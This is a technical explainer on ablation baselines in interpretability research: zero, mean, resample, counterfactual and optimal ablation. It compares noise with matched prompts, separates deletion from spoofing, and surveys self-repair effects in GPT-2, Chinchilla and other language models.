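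In a linear network, the controlled direct effect is the same for every constant, because the component's contribution cancels when we subtract one prompt's output from the other's. Zero and mean ablation therefore give the same value for this effect even when their gaps are very different. Pearl warns that in nonlinear systems the chosen constant affects the result, so it should represent the situation one wants to know about. He also explains that there is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct route from cause to outcome.

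In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug cures the patient only when taken with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug is 1, since the patient recovers with the drug and not without it. The controlled direct effect is 1 if the patient always takes aspirin and 0 if the patient never does. The natural direct effect is 0, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug fails without it. If aspirin cures nobody by itself, the natural indirect effect is also 0. Neither natural effect includes the drug's benefit, because all of it comes from combining the drug with aspirin.

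The result also depends on the starting point. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient has no effect, but taking it away from the treated patient prevents the recovery. Network experiments can also run in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for putting a value from the donor prompt into a run on the original prompt, which is ordinary resample ablation, and "denoising" for putting the original value into a run on the donor prompt.

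An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between noising and denoising. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron acts as an AND gate that combines the two words into the answer. When the donor prompt consists of random words, noising either component breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, but denoising the neuron does, because the neuron's restored value already includes what earlier components computed on the original prompt.

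*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, about 94 times as high. The paper measured a neuron's natural indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to its value for "man".

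Vig and colleagues could make both comparisons on the same sentence, whereas a patient cannot be both treated and untreated. In a related experiment on which person a pronoun refers to, replacing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as replacing those of all 144. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3% in the reported comparison, so these heads worked mostly independently. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is nonlinear.

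When the donor prompt is chosen independently of the input, each run still measures a natural indirect effect, that of changing the whole prompt to an unrelated one. Averaging over donors amounts to drawing the mediator from a fixed distribution. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines a "standardized" direct effect for experiments that draw the mediator this way, and the natural direct effect is a special case of it. The distribution may also depend on a chosen characteristic of the patient, much as causal scrubbing requires a donor to match the input on a chosen feature.

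### Gaussian noise against matched prompts

Before matched prompts became standard, some researchers added random noise to the original prompt instead of using a second one. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in 2023. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial encodings) of the key tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. To make a matched prompt, they replaced the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then worked in the denoising direction, restoring one component at a time to its value on the original prompt and measuring how much this recovered the right answer.

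They first tested the hypothesis that models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLP blocks. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with matched prompts. When they varied the number of blocks restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts.

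The peak also depended on restoring several blocks together. With noise and groups of five, it was 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects. But noise does not always exaggerate the peak. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, matched prompts gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts from the indirect object task. The matched version replaced it with the other name, turning "John and Mary ... John" into "John and Mary ... Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads. With logit difference as the metric, matched prompts detected seven heads, and noise detected the same seven and one more. With KL divergence, noise missed two of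 the seven and made head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) wrongly appear harmful to performance, although earlier work had found that this head helps by detecting the repetition.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. Part of their evidence comes from the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to into the answer. On intact prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names moves that attention to the other name, while adding noise splits it, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. By itself, this split is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a head that works normally might also attend to both names if it lacked information about which one was repeated.

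A further experiment, which corrupted the input and then restored the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, gives more convincing evidence. These outputs carry information to the name movers about which name to avoid, so restoring them should repair the answer. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the logit difference reached 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. The noise must have damaged something else that the name movers depend on.

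Noise and matched prompts also gave different results on a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Measured by logit difference, each method detected five helpful heads, and three were the same, so Zhang and Nanda's description of the two sets as mostly disjoint is too strong for this metric. Noise missed two heads that both matched prompts and more elaborate methods had found, and it marked three heads as harmful where matched prompts marked none.

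The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts, and noise only when the tokens cannot be aligned. Part of their reason is that a matched prompt produces ordinary activations. This holds for the run on the donor prompt, but restoring a component from the other prompt may create a combination as unfamiliar as in any other resample ablation. Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and did not test the noising direction.

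Which words the donor changes had a larger effect on the indirect object task than the choice between noise and a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with random names in place of the first two names and left the third unchanged, as in "Alice and Bob ... John". By logit difference, these were the helpful heads:

| Words changed in the donor | Helpful heads detected |
|---|---|
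| The repeated name's second mention | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
| The first two names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

Only head 9.9 is in both rows. The lower row contains all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads, probably because S-inhibition heads mostly indicate where the repeated name is. Restoring that signal in a sentence about Alice and Bob would make the name movers copy "Bob", which would not bring back "Mary". Restoring a name mover's own output brings "Mary" back directly. Both sets of heads belong to the known circuit, but an experimenter who used only one of these donors would have missed either the heads that control which name is avoided or most of the heads that write the answer.

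## Removing information versus inserting false information

A replacement value can make a model worse by removing information and by inserting false information. With the Kate and Tom donor, for example, the model loses the name head's push towards "Mary" and gains a false push towards "Kate". Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. They designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

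Spoofing takes two forms. The replacement may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, as with "Kate". It may also conflict with information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training and respond unpredictably.

### Two inputs and one component

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and two possible labels. One component alone determines the label. The intact model assigns probability 1 to the first label on $x$ and to the second label on $x'$.

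If the component's information disappeared and the model handled its absence sensibly, the model would give each label a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence from the intact output would then be $1 \cdot \ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. (The paper prints $\log 0.5$, a sign error, since a KL divergence can't be negative.) But if the experimenter inserts the component's output on $x'$ while the model processes $x$, the right label gets a probability of 0 and the KL divergence is infinite.

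The contrast remains when the model is a little less certain. Suppose it normally gives the right label a probability of 0.99. A hedged output of 0.5 then produces a gap of 0.64, and a confident output for the wrong input produces a gap of 4.50. If the two inputs are equally common, resample ablation uses the wrong one half the time, so its average gap is 2.25, about three and a half times the gap from hedging. Neither the hedged output nor the resampled one contains any information about the input, so the larger gap does not come from removing more information.

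### The best constant

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done on the task without the component. Their answer is to hold the component at the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

where $g(a)$ is the average loss with the component fixed at $a$ on every input. The optimal ablation gap is $g(a^*)$. No baseline that is independent of the input can give a smaller gap, and the proof has two steps:

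1. Draw the replacement value $A'$ from any distribution that does not depend on the input. For each particular value, the average loss over inputs is $g$ at that value. Averaging over the values gives a gap of $\mathbb{E}[g(A')]$.
2. By definition, $g(A') \ge g(a^*)$ for every value $A'$ can take, so the average is at least $g(a^*)$ too.

Zero and mean ablation are the cases where $A'$ has only one possible value. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose donor depends on the input.

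When later layers are linear and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean. Li and Janson point out that this holds even if the slope $s(x)$, the effect of the component on the output, varies between inputs, as long as the slope is independent of the component's own value. Without that independence, minimising $\mathbb{E}[s^2(a-A)^2]$ gives

$$a^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2 A]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

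The constant used in optimal ablation is a weighted average that gives more weight to inputs where the model's output depends more on the component. In a constructed example, a component outputs 5 on 10% of prompts, where the slope of the model's output with respect to the component's output is 1, and 0 on the other 90%, where later layers ignore it. The gap is 2.5 under zero ablation, 2.03 under mean ablation, 2.25 under resample ablation and 0 under optimal ablation, which uses a constant of 5. The component's output never varies on the prompts where it matters, so it carries no information that the model needs, and only optimal ablation shows this.

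The best constant can also differ from the mean under KL divergence. In another constructed example, the component's output is the logit difference between two answers. It is +4.6 on 90% of prompts and −4.6 on the rest, so the intact model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.99.

| Baseline | Value inserted | Probability of the more common answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
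| Mean | 3.68 | 0.975 | 0.37 |
| Resample | +4.6 or −4.6 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Optimal | 2.11 | 0.892 | 0.29 |

After zero ablation, the model's predictions don't reflect that one answer is more common, and after mean ablation they give that answer too high a probability. Ablating with the optimal constant produces the average of the intact model's predictions, which is the best possible output for a model that cannot tell the prompts apart.

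### What Li and Janson measured

Outside such small examples there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson started from the component's mean and improved the constant by gradient descent. They did this separately for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using one constant per token position and leaving the first position alone. For a head, they trained the 64 numbers it computes before its output matrix, so that the constant was limited to directions the head can write to.

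The table compares the resulting gaps, measured in KL divergence, with those from other baselines:

| Baseline | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

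Mean and optimal ablation would have the same gap in the linear case with squared error. Here, the optimal gap is a third of the mean gap for a typical component, so the average output is often far from the least harmful value.

Because no gap can be negative, the average of 0.0035 also means that no single component can have a gap above $156 \times 0.0035$, or about 0.55. Replacing any one of the model's heads or MLP blocks with a well-chosen constant therefore harms the model's performance only modestly.

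Counterfactual ablation is the standard of comparison because Li and Janson consider it the best earlier measure of deletion. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so their results must differ widely for some components. A high rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is therefore good evidence about the order of components, but only weak evidence about the size of their effects.

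Optimal ablation also changes how well a small circuit appears to work. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for small sets that reproduce the intact model's output on IOI, running a separate search for each baseline. With 1,000 connections kept and the rest ablated, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. This was even though optimal ablation used a single constant for all token positions, while mean ablation used a separate value for each.

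In a third experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the embeddings of the prompt's subject with a trained constant instead of adding Gaussian noise to them. They then restored groups of components, as in the earlier experiments with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Restoring groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

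So the constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Li and Janson trained each constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible, which may explain some of the higher peak. It can't explain the lower values in the middle layers, because the constants there were trained the same way.

Using the constant instead of noise also weakened an earlier conclusion about where the model retrieves facts. With noise, restoring groups of five MLP blocks at only the last subject token had a peak effect of 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% from restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the effect was 11.1% at the last token and 35.2% at every subject token, so the earlier subject tokens seem to matter more than the noise experiments suggested.

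### Is the excess gap all spoofing?

Li and Janson claim that when another method replaces a component's output with a value independent of the input, the amount by which its gap exceeds the optimal gap is "entirely caused by spoofing". For a typical component, the optimal gap is only 11% to 33% of the other gaps, so they conclude that zero, mean and resample ablation mostly measure spoofing.

Part of the claim follows from the definitions. Neither the optimal constant nor the other baseline carries any information about the input, so losing that information cannot account for the difference between them. But the excess can include damage that isn't caused by false information in the ordinary sense. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting them to their means did almost nothing. The optimal gap on the same text must then be close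 to zero, so nearly all the damage from zeroing counts as excess. Yet the zeros remove a constant that later layers rely on, rather than suggesting a different input. This counts as spoofing only because Li and Janson's second form includes any state that the model never encountered in training.

In a conference talk, Li and Janson give a separate argument based on counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation, since the donor is related to the input, but it still does more damage. Deleting information therefore can't explain the extra damage. This is good evidence that a matched donor's names insert false information, provided that the trained constant in optimal ablation is only a placeholder for the removed value.

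If the best constant were perfectly neutral, the optimal gap would equal the increase in loss from deletion alone. In practice, the gap can be too large or too small. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no value that produces a hedged output. Suppose that in the two-input example with probabilities of 0.99, later layers use only the component's sign, and the component is never exactly zero. Every nonzero constant then makes the model confident of one label, so the optimal gap is 2.25, far above the 0.64 that a hedged output would give.

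For components like this, Li and Janson propose training several constants and using whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. If two constants bring the gap close to zero, the component's useful output amounts to a choice between two classes. However, the test now depends on the input, because picking the better constant requires knowing which one suits it.

The optimal gap can also be too small for the experimenter's purpose, because the constant may supply part of the answer. In the example with a 90% common answer, the component is the model's only source of information, but the ablated model still picks the right answer on 90% of prompts. If every prompt had the same answer, a constant could supply it and the gap would be close to zero. Mean ablation over the same prompts also preserves a common answer, but a trained constant can write an answer that the component never wrote. Balancing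 the answers limits this problem. On IOI, a constant can't favour the right name on every prompt, though it can still indicate that a name comes next.

### Waking a mechanism that the model does not use

More seriously, the best constant could switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both output +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". Later layers use $A$ if its value is below 2 and otherwise use $B$. Since $A$ never exceeds 1, the model never uses $B$.

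| Baseline for $A$ | Squared-error gap |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 |
| Mean | 1 |
| Resample | 2 |
| Optimal (for example, 3) | 0 |

The optimal constant makes later layers switch to $B$, which gives the right answer every time. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, because the model could have done the task without $A$. But an experimenter who wants to know which component the model normally uses would draw the wrong conclusion.

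Training might not find this constant. For $a < 2$, the loss in the example is $a^2 + 1$, so gradient descent starting from the mean of 0 stays there and gives a gap of 1. Starting from the mean therefore gives some protection against distant, unnatural constants, but it also makes a reported "optimal" gap only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Li and Janson accept that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use, but they give three reasons for thinking that this is not a large problem:

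- A model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since keeping spare ones wastes capacity.
- Replacing components with constants only reduces the computation available to the model. Unlike fine-tuning, it adds no new way of transforming the input.
- Random circuits still do badly when the ablated components have trained constants.

The argument about wasted capacity is the weakest, because networks have parts that become useful after damage. Ahmad and colleagues found a late neuron in Gemma-2-9B that normally worked against the model's verdict on true and false statements. When they ablated the model's two main verdict neurons, the late neuron began to support the verdict, and its support grew with the strength of the ablation.

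The point about reduced computation is true, but it does not rule out the example above, in which the network already contained both mechanisms and the constant only selected between them.

The random circuits are more informative. Li and Janson drew random sets of 400 to 500 connections for IOI and compared them with circuits of similar size from their search:

| Baseline | Loss of random circuits | Loss of the circuit from the search |
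|---|---|---|
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 |
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.264 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.176 |

Trained constants brought the loss of random circuits 40% below its level under mean ablation, so the constants themselves account for some of the improvement in performance. But the random circuits remained far worse than the circuit found by the search, so the constants can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches in this test instead of the usual 10,000. In a smaller check, more training did not usually help the random circuits much.

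This control is not conclusive for circuits found by a search. A random circuit may have no working route from the names to the last token, and no constant could repair that. The search chooses the connections while training the constants, which contain up to about 19,000 adjustable numbers, so it can find combinations that work for unusual reasons. Testing such circuits on new kinds of prompts, as Drori did for weight-sparse models, would be a stricter check.

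Experiments with a related method, distributed alignment search (DAS), show that training can find hidden mechanisms. DAS trains a direction in a model's internal state so that swapping values along it between two prompts also swaps the answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models' normal answers did not change. Liu and Chen then applied DAS to these models.

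On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways, except with a type of pathway designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. On a task of choosing a singular or plural verb, GPT-2's own mechanism was easier to use, and at most 7% of the successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways. That share was 17% to 76% in the larger models.

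Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, which gives training less freedom than DAS does. Optimal ablation uses the same constant for every prompt and is trained to preserve the model's answer, whereas DAS can insert a different value each time and is trained to change the answer. Results from planted pathways also don't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of any standard type relied on later neurons working outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task relied on such neurons.

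Their test holds each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It could also be applied to a trained constant. If the gap grew sharply when later neurons were held within their normal ranges, the constant probably worked through an unnatural mechanism. However, the test missed nearly all wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways kept each neuron within its range and made only the combination unusual, flagging at most 2.6% of them.

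### The cost of training the constant

Optimal ablation requires a training run for each component or circuit. Li and Janson's circuit search took one to two hours on an 80 GB A100 GPU. They then retrained the constants for 10,000 batches before scoring the circuit, so that circuits from every search method had equally good constants.

The computation required also limits which search methods can use optimal ablation. The best constants depend on what else is ablated, so a method that tries removing one connection after another would have to retrain the constants for each candidate. Li and Janson avoided this by adjusting the choice of connections and the constants at the same time.

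Training each constant only once takes less compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, trained one vector per component before the search, starting from the mean. Each run had at most 1,000 steps and stopped early if the loss on held-out data did not improve for 150 steps.

Ablation constants optimized separately for each component may work poorly when several components are ablated together. Suppose two components always output the same bit, which is 1 on half the inputs, and later layers output the larger of the two values. If only one component is ablated, a constant of 0 does no harm, because the other component still supplies the bit. If both are set to 0, the output is always 0 and the mean squared error is 0.5. Setting both to 0.5 would halve the error to 0.25, but separate training would not find these values because it never ablates both components at once.

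*MIB* also scored its constants by how well the model predicted the correct text, rather than by how closely it matched the intact model. A constant can then lower the loss by correcting the model's mistakes, which reveals little about how the model normally works.

### Why "off-distribution" is a blunt objection

Critics of an ablation often say it takes the model off-distribution, meaning it creates an internal state that never occurs in normal use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, repeats the usual warning that behaviour broken this way is uninteresting for finding the relevant circuit.

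The objection applies to almost every ablation. A component's value is nearly determined by the values of the other components, so even a real value from another prompt creates a combination that the intact model would almost never produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for simple shapes in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. For every shape except a box aligned with the axes, some swap of this kind leaves the normal region. They also found that three common interventions moved language models' internal states further from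 their normal distribution than ordinary variation would: adding the difference between two class means, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a form of DAS.

An unusual state may be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a value, replacing 3 with 1 creates a new combination of values but does not change the output. Grant and colleagues contrast this with a small network in which one unit adds its first two inputs, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result only if it is positive. On the network's four normal states the result is 0, 0, −1 or −2, so the unit is always inactive. To turn a class B state into class A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class means. This changes the state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the result to 0.5. The network then outputs "A", but only because the intervention has activated a unit that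 no normal input activates.

The terms "deletion" and "spoofing" are more precise than "off-distribution", because a normal state can also give later layers false information. If an experimenter replaces the model's whole internal state at one layer with the state from another prompt, the model answers the other prompt. Li and Janson count this as spoofing, although every later layer receives an ordinary state.

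A state's distance from normal does not reliably separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Liu and Chen tested whether the distance to the nearest normal state could identify interventions that succeeded only because of a planted pathway. On the "he" or "she" task, this distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading successes were usually closer to normal states than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small push was enough to activate a planted pathway while the model's own mechanism needed a larger one. Tracking the effect in later layers worked much better, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

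*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score other models' answers during training, nevertheless flags a replaced activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal runs exceeds 2. This distance measures how far a point is from the mean in units of the data's spread. For bell-shaped data in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance of an ordinary point is about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for a head with 64 dimensions and about 28 for a 768-dimensional vector. Taken literally, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every normal activation.

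The library then labels a flagged replacement "pernicious" if it changes the result by at least 10% of the original difference, and "harmless" otherwise. But replacing the output of a component that matters will also have a large effect, so a rule based on distance and effect size cannot distinguish such a component from one whose replacement sets off a false signal.

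## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

Ablating a component that contributes strongly to the model's answer can have little effect under every baseline. This happens when later components change their outputs in ways that compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a logit while every other component keeps its normal output. To calculate it, an experimenter multiplies the output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the scale of the last normalisation step at its value from the intact run. Ablation measures the total effect, which is how much the logit changes when the experimenter replaces the output and lets all later components react.

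Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but zeroing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, so the rest of the network has made up for three quarters of the head's lost contribution.

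The baseline affects this calculation because the replacement value also has a direct effect. If the head's average output adds 0.4 to the right answer's logit, mean ablation removes only 1.6. If the logit again falls by 0.5, self-repair is 1.1.

At least three mechanisms can turn a direct effect of 2 into a total effect of 0.5. In these constructed cases, the figures are contributions to the right answer's logit:

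| Mechanism | Intact model | Head zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released opposition | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescaling | 2 + 12 = 14 | 1.125 × 12 = 13.5 | −0.5 |

With released opposition, a later component normally cancels most of the head's contribution, and stops once the head is ablated because there is nothing left to cancel. With a backup, a later component that normally adds nothing starts performing the head's function. With rescaling, no other component changes its output, but the final normalisation step scales up the remaining contributions.

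In all three cases, the model does 0.5 worse without the head, but 0.5 is not the amount the head itself writes to the output.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking their IOI circuit. When they mean-ablated all three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), using averages over three-name prompts from the same sentence template, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56.

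Wang and colleagues then measured the other heads' direct effects again, with the name movers still ablated. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors, and they named eight of these backup name movers. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to the repeated one. Two "negative name movers", which normally make the right name less likely, also had a weaker negative effect, and one of them (10.7) began to make the right name more likely. The small drop of 5% therefore reflects both the backup heads' larger contributions and the change in the negative name movers.

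Wang and colleagues also tried zero ablation, but found the results noisy and gave no figures. Their study doesn't show whether the same heads would respond to it in the same way.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were ablated raised the AUC to 0.94. Some of that improvement is circular, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads for their large direct effects after the same ablation.

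### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time at the last token. They used resample ablation and needed 15 donor prompts from the same dataset because the effect varied considerably between donors. They described zero, mean and noise ablation as alternatives but did not compare them experimentally.

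For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer changed the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks, mostly because they lowered the logit less.

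Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because of dropout. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they present this as conjecture.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead tested individual heads on ordinary text, with up to a million tokens per model, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used resample ablation with activations taken from unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

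Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied too much between tokens for a simple rule such as "70% of the effect comes back" to hold. On some tokens the network compensated for more than the head had contributed, so it did better without the head.

Part of the response came from a few neurons in the last MLP block that normally oppose the head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the block has 11,008 neurons. Which neurons responded varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

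### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Before the final matrix, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a component usually changes that length, so the contributions of all the other components change scale even if their outputs stay the same. Let $S$ be the divisor in the intact run and $S'$ the divisor after ablation. For a head with no later components to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

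$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right answer's logit is 14, the head contributes 2 and zeroing it makes the stream 5% shorter. Then $S/S'$ is 1.053 and the logit falls by 1.37 instead of 2. If the head had contributed only 0.5, the logit would have risen by 0.21. At this amount of shortening, removing any head that contributes less than 5% of the logit makes the logit go up.

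The logit difference is less sensitive to this rescaling. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 and the head supplies 2 of that lead, ablating the head leaves 1.5, which rescaling increases to only 1.58. Rescaling multiplies the remaining lead by a positive number, so it cannot change which name is ahead.

How much the stream shrinks depends on the baseline. Let $u$ be the sum of all the other terms in the stream, $m$ the head's average output and $V$ the variance of its output, added up over all entries. If the other terms stay fixed and the donor is independent of the input, the squared length after ablation is:

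- $|u|^2$ for zero ablation
- $|u+m|^2$ for mean ablation
- $|u+m|^2 + V$ on average for resample ablation

Resample ablation leaves a longer residual stream than mean ablation because the donor's output varies as much as the original did. Zero ablation leaves the shortest stream if the head's average output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream. In a constructed example, the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head adds 4 in the same direction, of which 1 is its average output and 3 is specific to the prompt. The donor adds the same average plus 3 at right angles. The stream's length falls from 14 to 10 under zero ablation, 11 under mean ablation and 11.4 under resample ablation, so normalisation scales up what remains by factors of 1.40, 1.27 and 1.23 relative to the original run.

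Rushing and Nanda's measurements follow this order for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, zero ablation reduced the residual stream's norm in 100% of cases, mean ablation in 98.75% and resample ablation in 90.66%. Only normalisation follows the last layer's heads in this model, so any self-repair of those heads must come from rescaling. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been to raise it. For one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, however, all three ablations changed the normalisation scale by similar amounts.

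Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across models and layers. They call the figure directional because they counted only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these restrictions, a few tokens with tiny direct effects produce extreme percentages.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling played a much smaller role in their study of true and false statements. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in three neurons that responded strongly when the researchers altered the model's main verdict neurons. The two results are compatible because replacing a neuron's value with its value on the partner statement changed the scale by at most 8%. The researchers also measured how single neurons responded, rather than a head's total self-repair.

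### Normal working or a product of the baseline?

Rescaling is a side effect of the intervention, and an experimenter can remove it by holding the normalisation factors at their intact values. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but discovering rescaling made them more cautious. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be uninteresting effects of putting the model in a state that did not occur in training. False information from a donor (spoofing) could also trigger a response that losing the head alone would not.

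The opposition that an ablation releases can be observed in the intact model. If a later component's direct effect is negative there and depends on the head's output, the opposition is part of how the model normally works. A component that is inactive on every normal input and becomes active only after an ablation would be much stronger evidence that the ablation created the response.

A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a component responds gradually or switches on at some point. The straight lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted are more informative because they cover a range of doses, from +1 (the verdict neuron's normal value) through 0 (no verdict signal) to −1 (its value on the partner statement).

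For example, one late neuron in Mistral-7B has a fitted contribution on true statements of −0.80 when the dose of the verdict signal is +1, −0.40 at 0 and about zero at −1. Removing the signal therefore halves the neuron's opposition, and an ordinary ablation study would count the 0.40 difference as self-repair. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 moved against the verdict neurons, as this one did, and 16 moved with them.

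If a neuron follows such a line, the baseline determines how much self-repair the experimenter sees. Take the earlier hypothetical verdict neuron that outputs 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and a later neuron with a slope of −0.4. The change in the later neuron's contribution is −0.4 times the change in dose:

| Baseline | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1.0 | −0.2 |
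| Mean | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Resample | 0 or +0.8 | 0 or +0.8 |

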